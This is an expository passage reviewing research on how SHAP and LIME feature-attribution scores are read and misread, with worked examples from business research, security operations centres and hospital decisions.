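*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how common this is. Of more than 700 business papers that cited LIME or SHAP, 150 had used one of the methods to explain a model, 109 of them in top journals. In 42% of the 150, the researchers used the scores to draw conclusions about the data, not just about the model. A later version of the study extends the search to January 2026 and covers 181 papers.

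Some of these conclusions came with practical advice. Park and Kim (2024) claimed that SHAP explanations offer guidance on which smartphone features customers prefer. Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda (2023) claimed that their SHAP explanations revealed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. Berger (2023) recommended a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method for estimating such relationships.

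This kind of advice is sound only if the score describes the model correctly, the model describes the data correctly, and the pattern in the data reflects a cause. Ragodos and colleagues tested the first two conditions together by comparing the scores with each feature's *marginal effect*, which is how much the outcome changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. They note that even a correct marginal effect only describes a pattern in the data unless further assumptions hold, for example that no important variable is missing.

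### Reading direction and strength from the scores

The researchers used simulated data (81 datasets in the later version), so they knew the true effects. They made the outcome a linear function of the features, because a method that fails on such simple data is unlikely to succeed on anything harder. They then tested three ways in which published papers read the scores:

| Reading | Test |
|---|---|
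| A positive score means that the feature raises the outcome | Do the signs of the scores match the signs of the true effects? |
| A larger score means a stronger effect | Does the order of the scores match the order of the true effects? |
| The top few features matter most | Are they the features with the largest true effects? |

The scores typically did not match the true effects, even in sign, and the mismatch grew with the number of features. This happened even when the features were independent and the model included all the relevant ones and predicted well.

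For SHAP, the main reason is what the score measures. In a linear model with independent features, it is:

score = effect per unit × (feature's value − average value)

Suppose a hotel guest's satisfaction falls by 0.05 points for every minute of waiting at check-in, and the average wait is 20 minutes. A guest who waited 10 minutes gets a score of +0.5 for waiting, and one who waited 30 minutes gets −0.5. Someone who reads the sign as the direction of the effect would conclude from the first guest's score that waiting makes people happier. If waits are spread evenly around the average, this reading is wrong for half the guests, even though every score is correct.

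The size of a score can mislead in the same way. Suppose one feature has twice the effect of another per standard deviation. A guest who is 0.2 standard deviations above average on the stronger feature and 1.5 above on the weaker one gets scores of 0.4 and 1.5. If the two features are independent and normally distributed, the weaker feature gets the larger score for about 30% of guests.

Averaging the sizes of the scores over many guests restores the right order here, but not for every model. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. For any single prediction, SHAP gives all the features equal scores, whatever their values. If two features have values of 5 and 0.2, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

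SHAP plots often show each feature's value next to its score, so a careful reader can see that long waits go with negative scores. Ragodos and colleagues recommend a similar correction, dividing each score by the difference between the feature's value and its average. For both guests this gives −0.05 points per minute, the true effect. The sign test is therefore stronger evidence against a common way of reading SHAP scores than against the scores themselves.

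LIME's coefficients are meant to represent marginal effects, so they should be easier to read this way. But earlier research found that the original version of LIME multiplies the model's slope for each feature by a different constant, which can change how the features rank. LIME's default bands also discard information about the slope, so Ragodos and colleagues turned them off to give LIME a better chance of performing well.

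Errors were more likely when features were correlated, when the model was less accurate, and with some settings of the explanation software. Changing LIME's settings helped considerably. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models seemed promising, but the later version's main text and appendix conflict on whether it improves the signs of SHAP scores. Combining LIME and SHAP scores for the same model did not help.

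None of these remedies removed the problem. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the scores to propose hypotheses and then test them by other means.

### A copy that the model ignores

Correlated features are especially difficult because experts disagree about what the correct score is. Suppose a company's model predicts which customers will leave. It outputs X1, which is 1 if the customer called support, and ignores a second feature, X2. In the company's records, X2 always equals X1, and both are 1 for half the customers.

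For a customer with a 1 for both, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the two SHAP scores must add up to 0.5. How SHAP divides this amount depends on how it fills in absent features:

| Features present | Average output, absent features filled in independently | Average output, absent features filled in according to the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
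| X2 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values (X1, X2)** | **0.5, 0** | **0.25, 0.25** |

The two columns differ only when X2 is present and X1 is absent. Independent filling draws X1 at random, so the average output stays at 0.5. Filling by correlation sets X1 to 1 to match X2. Whichever feature comes first then adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for independent filling. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. An engineer can change X2 while holding the other inputs fixed, and this never affects the output, so X2's score should be zero. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP using the correlations between inputs and treated independent filling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent filling is the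 correct definition.

They also ran experiments on linear models, where independent filling came closer to the correct scores. However, they defined the correct score as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is what independent filling is designed to calculate in a linear model, so the experiments illustrate their definition but are weak evidence for it.

Kumar and colleagues argue that both approaches have serious problems. Independent filling gives the model customers with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, who do not exist. A more complicated model would have learned nothing about such customers, so its outputs for them could be arbitrary, yet they would affect the scores. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that discriminated against people in real records but behaved differently on the artificial records that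 KernelSHAP creates, so the explanation did not reveal the discrimination.

Filling by correlation avoids impossible records, but the scores then depend on which columns are in the table. Suppose a model flags customers only if their contract ends soon (A) and they have complained (B). If A and B are independent and each is true for half the customers, both get a score of 0.375 for a flagged customer. If someone adds a third column, C, that is an exact copy of B, the score for A rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each. The contract now looks 2.5 times as important as the complaint, although every prediction is the same. Kumar and colleagues warn that if B were a protected characteristic and C a perfect substitute for it, two fairness audits could reach different results in this way.

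Retraining could also shift importance from X1 to X2, as it did with overlapping features in the intrusion detectors. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. If a business researcher reports that calls matter more than X2, that ranking may only reflect one particular training run.

### Adding causal knowledge

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose filling in absent features according to what would happen if someone set the known ones in the real world:

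v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here E is the average, f is the model, and X_S = x_S means that the features in S have this customer's values. The word "do" means that someone sets those values instead of merely observing them. The scores for the two identical columns then depend on what X2 stands for:

| What X2 records | Causal relationship | Score for X1 (call) | Score for X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
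| A voucher that support sends to every caller | The call causes the voucher | 0.5 | 0 |
| A bad review | A faulty product causes both the call and the review | 0.5 | 0 |
| A service outage | The outage causes the call | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three rows use the same model and records. The voucher gets no credit because sending someone a voucher doesn't make them call. An outage does make people call, so it gets credit for its indirect effect on the prediction. An *asymmetric* version, which considers only orders in which causes come before effects, would give the outage the full 0.5 and the call nothing.

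Heskes and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals (6,117 and 6,241). With independent filling, SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal version also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so its explanations reflected that 13°C is mild for December but not for October. The asymmetric version gave most of the weight to the season.

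The user has to supply a rough order of causes and decide whether the remaining correlations come from hidden common causes or from features that influence each other, but doesn't need a complete causal diagram. In the bicycle example, the researchers specified that the season affects the weather. Mistakes here can change the scores, especially in the asymmetric version. For a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1, declaring that one feature comes first changes the scores from 0.25 each to 0 and 0.5.

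The three ways of filling in absent features support different claims:

| Absent features | What a non-zero score supports | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in independently | The model's output depends on this input | How customers with this feature differ from others |
| Filled in according to correlations | Knowing this feature helps to predict the model's output | That the model uses the feature |
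| Filled in according to a causal diagram | Changing this feature in the world would affect the prediction, if the diagram is right | That it would affect the real outcome |

An engineer debugging a model should therefore probably use independent filling and check how the model behaves on unlikely inputs. The correlations are more useful to an auditor looking for proxies for a protected characteristic. A manager who wants fewer customers to leave needs evidence about what causes them to leave, which none of these scores provides.

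### Changing the record or changing the customer

Even causal Shapley values explain the prediction, and changing a prediction is not the same as changing what happens. Suppose a company finds that customers who use its app renew more often. Half of all customers are satisfied, but the company has no record of who they are:

| | Use the app | Renew |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 80% | 90% |
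| Dissatisfied customers | 20% | 40% |

Satisfaction is a *hidden common cause* that makes people more likely to use the app and to renew. The app itself has no effect on renewal. Among app users, 80% are satisfied, so their renewal rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. The renewal rate is 50% among non-users and 65% overall.

A model that predicts renewal from app use alone would correctly predict that 80% of users and 50% of non-users would renew. SHAP would give app use a score of +0.15 for a user, the difference between 80% and the average of 65%. Changing a record from "no app" to "app" would raise the prediction by 30 percentage points. But if the company persuaded every customer to install the app, 65% would still renew. Advice to promote the app would therefore be useless, even though the score describes the model correctly and the model fits the data.

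Adding more features can create a misleading score. Suppose half of all customers plan to leave, and half have had a billing error, independently of their plans. Customers call support if either is true. The best possible model that uses both calls and billing errors will give callers without a billing error a 100% chance of planning to leave, and callers with one a 50% chance.

For a caller with a billing error, filling by correlation gives the error a score of −0.083. A manager might conclude that billing errors help to keep customers, although they have no connection with anyone's plans. The error is only another possible reason for the call. Statisticians call this *collider bias* because two causes lead to the same effect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that such false associations can arise with only two features and that correcting them requires knowledge of how the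 data were generated. When they applied modified Shapley values that use this knowledge, some associations disappeared or reversed.

A researcher also has to specify which causal question they are using the scores to answer. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) points out that Shapley values mean different things depending on what they are used to explain. For a discount, they might explain which customers received it, how much customers spent, or whose spending it changed most. Income could rank first for one of these and last for another.

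### Necessary or sufficient for the prediction

A more modest question is whether a highly ranked feature is necessary or sufficient for the prediction. The feature is *necessary* if changing it would change the prediction, and *sufficient* if it would produce the prediction on its own.

A SHAP score doesn't always show whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. Suppose one model flags a customer who has complained, has a contract ending soon, or both, while a second model flags only customers with both features. For a customer with both, SHAP with an all-zero reference gives each feature a score of 0.5 in either model. Yet each feature is sufficient but not necessary in the first model, and necessary but not sufficient in the second.

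In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) tested LIME and SHAP rankings on models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. To measure necessity, they altered one feature at a time and recorded how often the prediction changed. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value into sites with the opposite prediction and recorded how often those predictions switched. They think a good ranking should put the most necessary and most sufficient features first.

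For two of the four models, a naive Bayes classifier and a combination of several models, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first in both LIME's and SHAP's rankings. Both methods passed the necessity test for the random forest. SHAP did better on sufficiency, where its rankings were fairly consistent with the measured scores for all four models.

The test has two limitations. It changes features independently, which can create unrealistic sites. It also compares feature rankings for individual sites with each feature's average necessity or sufficiency over many sites. The models were also right about only 71% to 75% of the validation sites, so a feature necessary for the prediction may not be a reliable sign of oil.

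Research in 2026 has extended these tests to other kinds of explanation. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) applies them to models that read measurements over time, such as sensor data. Its combined measure is the probability that a set of time segments passes both tests:

PNS = P(keeping only these segments preserves the prediction, and removing them changes it)

In the OR and AND examples, neither feature would meet this standard alone, but the two together would. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also combines necessity and sufficiency, but calculates them from a causal model, which the user must supply or estimate.

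*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the reasons language models give for their decisions. Each model listed three features in order of importance, and the researchers measured how necessary and how sufficient each feature was. The average correlation between the stated order and the measured one ranged from 0.014 to 0.755, depending on the model, the task and the measure. The two measures did not always rank the features in the same order, so a single list of "the most important features" may not match both.

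### A causal method for process monitoring

Companies also use models to predict how an ongoing case will end, such as whether a loan application will succeed. These *process monitors* read a log of events in the order they happened. LIME and SHAP are the most popular ways to explain their predictions, but both can alter one event without accounting for how that would affect later ones. For example, they might delete the submission of an application and keep its approval.

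Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, developed a method called AC4PM that considers only sequences the process could produce. A simulator, which the user can supply or a program can learn from past cases, generates cases similar to the one in question. The method picks out those for which the monitor makes a different prediction and looks for the smallest sets of changed events that account for the difference. Each event then gets a *degree of responsibility*:

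responsibility = 1 / (number of events in the smallest cause, plus any others that must stay fixed)

An event gets a responsibility of 1 if changing it alone would change the prediction, and 1/2 if one other event must change too. This score separates the two customer models that SHAP could not distinguish. Each feature would get 1/2 in the OR model, because both must change to remove the flag, and 1 in the AND model, because changing either is enough.

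Yaacov and colleagues compared AC4PM with LIME and SHAP on 22 datasets from nine real event logs, with up to 130,000 cases and up to 1,800 events per case. AC4PM's explanations were generally more stable and shorter, and it ran fast enough to be practical. Stability and brevity are useful, but an explanation with both can still be wrong, as the intrusion-detection studies showed. The results also depend on how well the simulator represents the process.

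AC4PM explains why the monitor made its prediction, not why the case ended as it did. For example, a particular clerk's involvement may cause the monitor to predict that an application will fail, but the clerk may not be causing failures and may only be receiving the most difficult applications.

### Evidence for a causal claim

To claim that the app increases renewals, the company needs a causal model, an intervention or an experiment. With a causal model, it would state which factors affect both app use and renewal, measure them, and compare customers who are alike in those respects. If satisfaction is the only such factor, the renewal rate that would result from giving everyone the app is:

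P(renew | do(app)) = Σ P(renew | app, satisfaction) × P(satisfaction)

= 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

The sum runs over satisfied and dissatisfied customers and weights each group by its share of all customers, not its share of app users, so the result is 65% instead of 80%. The calculation requires data on satisfaction, for instance from a survey. It fails if another common cause is missing, and SHAP scores can't show whether one is.

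The company could also run an experiment by giving the app to randomly chosen customers and comparing their renewal rate with that of the other customers. Satisfied customers should then be about equally common in both groups, even if nobody knows who they are. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in renewals from 65% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,400 customers per group. If installing the app is voluntary, the company should compare everyone it offered the app to with everyone it didn't, because customers who accept the offer are likely to be more satisfied already.

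## Security operations centres: what analysts need beyond highlighted features

A security analyst often has just a few minutes to decide whether an alert is a real attack, so importance scores are useful only if they help with that decision.

A *security operations centre* (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, often around the clock. Its software collects records from firewalls, servers and laptops, and raises an alert when a rule or a model flags something. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises get more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep up, and that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

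Most centres divide their analysts into three tiers. Tier 1 does *triage*, checking each new alert and either closing it or passing it to Tier 2. Tier 2 investigates those alerts by combining records from several systems. Tier 3 hunts for attacks that set off no alert, does forensic work and improves the detection rules.

### Checking the model and understanding the event

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners about machine-learning tools. Only two were security analysts by job title and seven were managers. The researchers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help:

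| Explanation | Example for a file that a model calls malicious | Participants who expected it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The file contacts servers known to control malware | 15 |
| Prediction confidence | The model is 90% confident | 14 |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known malware files | 16 |
| Highlighted history | The same file appeared in earlier attacks | 16 |

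These totals are close, but participants wanted the four for different purposes. Ten wanted to check whether the model was right, and they most often mentioned highlighted features (seven people) and confidence (six) for this. An expert can compare the highlighted features with the signs they would look for themselves.

Nine participants wanted to understand the event. Some thought that highlighted features or similar examples would help, but nobody mentioned confidence. One manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light", which leaves the driver to find out what is wrong. He wanted to know which addresses and ports to block to stop an intruder from reaching other machines.

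The same manager acknowledged that a specific instruction can make an incident worse if it is wrong. Another manager's centre already had *playbooks* (approved step-by-step responses to particular events), which a tool's advice might contradict.

Participants also feared that explanations would overload analysts or mislead them. One engineer worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. A manager said he had not yet found a tool that removed the need to investigate an alert. If analysts will investigate anyway, an explanation has to make the investigation shorter or better.

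Hand-written rules are not always easier to understand than machine-learning models. When a rule produces a puzzling alert, analysts at one company look for the person who wrote it to explain it. A machine-learning model has no such author, and a list of features is a poor substitute for that person's explanation.

### SHAP and LIME on a scan alert

Mink and colleagues asked about explanations in general, while Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed LIME and SHAP results to ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. The study used two alerts about a port scan. One came from a hand-written rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and participants saw it with no explanation, with LIME and with SHAP.

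Each explanation listed the three features with the highest scores and described what they meant. These were SHAP's:

| Feature | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | IPv6 with "no next header" | 0.18 |
| Time to live from source to destination | 254 | 0.14 |
| TCP window size announced by the source | 0 | 0.09 |

Participants found the rule-based alert detailed and easy to understand, which is unsurprising because most were used to such alerts. The rule also describes what a scan looks like, whereas SHAP's list includes nothing about repeated connections.

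The scores gave some participants new ideas. One said that LIME and SHAP showed features "I never would have thought of checking" and that starting with the most important ones would speed up the work. But participants as a group did not think either kind of alert was faster to analyse, and they thought the machine-learning alert required more knowledge.

An unfamiliar feature can be a discovery or a dataset artifact. Time to live, for example, revealed the shortcut in the campus password-guessing data. Eriksson and Grov did not test whether the three features were meaningful signs of a scan, so the participant's enthusiasm is not evidence that they were.

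Many analysts wanted to know more about the model than LIME and SHAP showed, although the researchers had expected them to want its details hidden. These analysts also wanted to know what had triggered the alert, whether the traffic was internal, what services the machine ran, how often the rule or model had been right before, and how colleagues had handled similar alerts. Most of this information was not an input to the neural network, so no attribution method could have supplied it.

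### A failed login for "admin"

The largest of these studies, *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), combined 248 survey responses with interviews of 24 analysts (nine from Tier 1, 11 from Tier 2 and four from Tier 3). During triage, the interviewees wanted short summaries, known signs of attack and clear next steps, and they rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores. Tier 3 analysts had more use for details of the model.

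Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the problem with one log entry. At 10:41:17 on January 15, a computer called host01 recorded a failed password for the "invalid user" admin from the address 192.168.3.45. The attempt used SSH (Secure Shell), a common way to log in remotely.

In their illustration, SHAP gives high scores to "invalid user", "admin" and the address. LIME highlights "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin". Both lists suggest that the model is responding to sensible signs, but they mostly repeat the log line. The analyst still has four questions to answer:

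| Question | What the log line shows | Where to find the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account is it? | host01 has no account called "admin" | Records of who uses the machine at 192.168.3.45 |
| What happened before? | One failed attempt | Login records from host01 and other computers |
| What is normal here? | Nothing | Schedules of security scans and automatic jobs, and this machine's past behaviour |
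| What should I do? | Nothing | The playbook, the importance of host01 and the other three answers |

An analyst can learn more from the line than the scores show. Because the account does not exist, no password would have worked. Addresses that begin with 192.168 belong to private networks, so the attempt probably came from inside the organisation. The cause may be innocent, such as a colleague who typed the wrong name. But an attack from inside would be more worrying than one from outside, because the attacker would already control a machine on the network.

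Three machines that call for different responses could produce the same log line, and therefore the same SHAP scores. If the address in the log belongs to a scanner that the security team runs every Monday morning, the analyst can close the alert. If it belongs to a server whose backup job still uses an old username, someone should correct the job. If it belongs to a laptop that has tried "admin" on 40 computers in ten minutes, the analyst should probably disconnect the laptop.

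The owner of a flagged laptop may be a victim rather than an attacker. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) cites incident-response guidance that separates detecting an anomaly from the investigation that confirms or refutes it. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise accepts SHAP scores as support for a conclusion in a forensic report, but not as proof of malicious intent.

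Rastogi and colleagues propose a more helpful explanation of the alert. It reports repeated attempts from the same address on several computers, states that "admin" is not a valid user on host01, and links the activity to a known password-guessing campaign. The repeated attempts are valuable new information, but the note about the username only restates the log. The link to the campaign needs checking, because many private networks use the address 192.168.3.45 and a match on the address alone would not be evidence of a link. The explanation also leaves out who uses the machine.

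Interviewees wanted to see how alerts fit together, so the researchers also sketch an explanation of a longer sequence of events. In their example, a password attempt for "admin" fails, "admin" gains full control of host01 within a minute, and host01 then connects to an outside address. Together these events are far more alarming than the failed login alone. The proposed summary describes them as brute-force access, followed by privilege escalation and possible data theft.

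However, the sequence contains only one failed password and no successful login, so brute-force access is a guess, and an analyst should look for a successful login before accepting it. The summary also classifies the activity under "Windows Command Shell", although the `su` command in the log belongs to Linux and similar systems. A hurried reader could easily miss both problems because the rest of the story is plausible.

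### Accepting a less accurate system

Rastogi and colleagues report that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The support they quote is thin and comes mainly from one analyst, who said that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time in almost 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong.

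Whether explanations save time overall depends on how much time the wrong ones waste. If 60% of explanations are correct and each saves four minutes, while each wrong one wastes six, the average saving is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 minutes. This ignores any attacks that analysts miss because of a wrong explanation. Experience may not help much in avoiding such misses, since an analyst who closes a real alert by mistake may never find out.

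A less accurate detector may still be the better choice if it explains its verdicts. Suppose one detector is right about 90 of every 100 alerts but gives no reasons, so analysts follow it. Another is right about only 80, but its explanations let analysts catch 15 of its 20 errors without overruling any correct verdicts. The second detector leads to 95 correct decisions, five more than the first. Eriksson and Grov similarly argue that a model with more false alerts may sometimes be preferable if analysts can understand them more easily.

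But if the explanations are persuasive and analysts catch only two of the 20 errors, they make 82 correct decisions, fewer than with the unexplained detector. Analysts might be equally willing to accept the system in both cases, because willingness depends on how relevant the evidence *seems*. A centre choosing a tool should therefore test the tool's explanations on alerts it gets wrong.

Rastogi and colleagues also describe a small pilot in which analysts handled ten alerts. With explanations adapted to their role, the average time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% for basic explanations. The description omits how many analysts took part and how many alerts they judged correctly. Matching the model's confidence is also a questionable goal, because a model can be confident and wrong.

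### Right verdicts without the right reasons

Most of this evidence concerns what people say they want, but *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) measured what analysts do. Twelve full-time analysts from one European SOC had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own workplace and explain each verdict in writing. They used their normal tools and no AI.

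Of the 72 verdicts, 60 were correct (83%). Four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who called everything a false alarm would have scored 67%. Only 23 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation, based on the results for each case (the paper's overall count is 22).

| Case | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan | 12 | 8 |
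| Permitted traffic from developers | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated data packets on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | 10 | 4 |

The scan was easiest to explain because the organisation's equipment list identified the machine as a scanner. The developer traffic looked normal to nearly everyone, but only one person gave the right reason. Understanding the traffic required knowing how that business operated, and the alert did not include that information.

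Participants often complained of missing information, although nearly all of what they asked for was in the logs or the equipment list. The three best performers compared several fields and checked them against that list. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. Some analysts may have understood more than they wrote in the roughly five minutes they spent on each case. The 12 participants all came from one centre, so they cannot represent the profession.

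The results also complicate comparisons between attribution scores and the features analysts name, such as the comparison at TalTech. If analysts often reach the right verdict but can't correctly state their reasons, the reasons they give are an unreliable standard for an individual alert.

Moosmann and colleagues did not test whether explanations from software would have helped. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, comes closer. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation:

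| Explanation of the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual (what would change the recommendation) | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with text on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

A counterfactual might show that the alert would have a lower priority if its source were not on a list of known threats. The analyst can then check the list. Text explanations were the fastest to read, but novices sometimes accepted them without question.

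The percentages make this evidence look stronger than it is. Each is based on only 96 decisions, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Every condition in the study included an explanation, but none used LIME or SHAP. Rajhans does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right, so participants might have done just as well by always following them.

AI agents can now do triage, but they have trouble with some of the same questions. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on alerts from cloud systems. For suspected password guessing, the agent recognised 99.3% of real attacks but rejected only 61.0% of false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 such alerts were real, it would pass on nearly all 50, along with about 370 false alarms. It is easy to detect repeated failed logins but much harder to establish that they are normal for a particular organisation.

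### Turning scores into sentences

Language models can turn a list of scores into text that analysts can read quickly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, recommends them partly because current explanations often fail to match the concepts analysts use. However, a model may write a convincing explanation that does not describe the detector.

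*Can LLMs Explain AI?* (Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two language models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, can name the features that most influenced an intrusion detector without seeing any LIME or SHAP scores. The detectors were random forests trained on three intrusion datasets. For each one, the language models received a description of the detector and its features, 50 rows of data and 50 predictions.

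On average, 67% of GPT-5's top three features matched those from LIME and SHAP, compared with 33% for GPT-OSS-20B. Because one dataset had only six features and another had nine, random picks would have matched about 34% of the time, so GPT-OSS-20B did no better than chance.

Both models overrated the "user agent", which identifies the software making a request. It sounds relevant to security, but its SHAP score was close to zero. GPT-5 matched LIME and SHAP perfectly only on the dataset where the top features were failed logins, login attempts and the reputation of the internet address. Most security experts would also have guessed those features. This is a serious weakness for checking a detector, because a language model that guessed from general knowledge would probably describe a sensible detector even if the real one relied on a recording artifact.

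Freitas and colleagues report that including the LIME and SHAP results in the prompt made the explanations much more faithful, but they give no figure for the improvement. They then asked 38 people to choose between three presentations of the results. Twenty-two preferred GPT-5's text, 13 preferred GPT-OSS-20B's and three preferred the plain LIME and SHAP charts.

Only six of the 38 participants described their knowledge of cybersecurity as advanced or specialist. Participants found the charts and the text about equally suitable for technical users: 21 approved of the charts, 19 of GPT-5's text and 23 of GPT-OSS-20B's. The study did not test whether anyone made better decisions with the text. Even text that described the scores faithfully would lack facts that the detector never received, such as who uses the machine at 192.168.3.45.

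Language models may be more useful for collecting those facts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study in which researchers worked inside a SOC and saw analysts repeatedly gather evidence from separate systems before making a decision that depended on local knowledge. The researchers built an AI assistant that gathers the evidence and drafts the report but leaves the decision to the analyst. They first used it for their own triage, then offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months of the study. For the failed login, such an assistant could look up the machine's owner, its recent login attempts and the scan schedule, and the analyst could check each answer against the original record.

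## Hospital decisions: SHAP scores with and without a clinical reading

Security analysts said they wanted local facts alongside the scores, but none of the SOC studies tested whether an expert reading of SHAP scores changes people's decisions. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this in a hospital experiment. 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients before surgery, then decided again after seeing an AI system's advice. The advice came in three formats, with six cases for each.

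A made-up case shows how the formats differ. Suppose the system recommends six units of red blood cells, and the average for its reference patients is two:

| Format | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Result only | Prepare 6 units |
| Result with SHAP | The same, plus three scores: haemoglobin +2.5, type of operation +1.2, body weight +0.3 |
| Result with SHAP and a clinical explanation | The same, plus a sentence: the patient is already anaemic, and this operation often causes heavy bleeding |

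The scores add up to the four extra units. The sentence explains why a doctor might care about them.

### How far the advice moved the doctors

The experiment measured acceptance by *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the system's:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

A doctor who first plans two units, sees advice to prepare six and settles on four has a weight of advice of 2/4, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1. The measure is undefined if the doctor's first answer already matches the advice.

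These were the average weights and the scores from a standard usability questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 100. Faculty are senior staff doctors, fellows are training in a specialty, and residents are at an earlier stage of training.

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all clinicians (approximate) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
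| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability, all clinicians | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Usability, faculty | 60.7 | 78.4 | 78.9 |

Faculty were the most sceptical of a result without an explanation, but the explanations reduced their scepticism to the residents' level. The clinical explanation barely changed how usable faculty found the system, but it still moved them further towards the advice. The differences among fellows were not statistically significant, perhaps because they already gave the result a lot of weight without an explanation.

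The effect also varied by department. In emergency medicine, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP and 0.83 with the clinical explanation. In the surgical departments, it rose from 0.48 to 0.50 and 0.58 respectively, which could easily be due to chance.

Doctors who got the clinical explanation always got the SHAP scores too, so the experiment can't show whether the scores added anything to the explanation. Part of the effect may also come from reading text instead of a chart. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method among medical students and members of the public, and found that format often mattered more than content and that people tended to prefer text.

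The effect of SHAP scores alone may not carry over to other decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for simulated patients. AI advice strongly influenced the doses, but adding simple feature importance scores did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the scores were also unrelated to whether the scores had changed their prescriptions. This is a reason to be careful with the usability ratings in the blood-product experiment, since doctors may like an explanation they don't use, or be influenced by one without noticing.

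### Moving towards wrong advice

A higher weight of advice improves decisions only if the advice is right. Suppose again that a doctor plans two units and the system recommends six. If the patient needs six, raising the weight from 0.50 to 0.73 cuts the average shortfall from 2 units to about 1.1. If the patient needs two, the same change raises the average excess from 2 units to about 2.9.

A good explanation would therefore raise the weight of right advice and lower the weight of wrong advice. An overall average can't show whether this happened. Suppose the advice is right in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% the doctor's first plan was right:

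| | Weight of right advice | Weight of wrong advice | Average weight | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.45 units |
| Explanation B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.68 units |

Both explanations would look equally successful in the blood-product experiment, although doctors using the first would make errors about twice as large.

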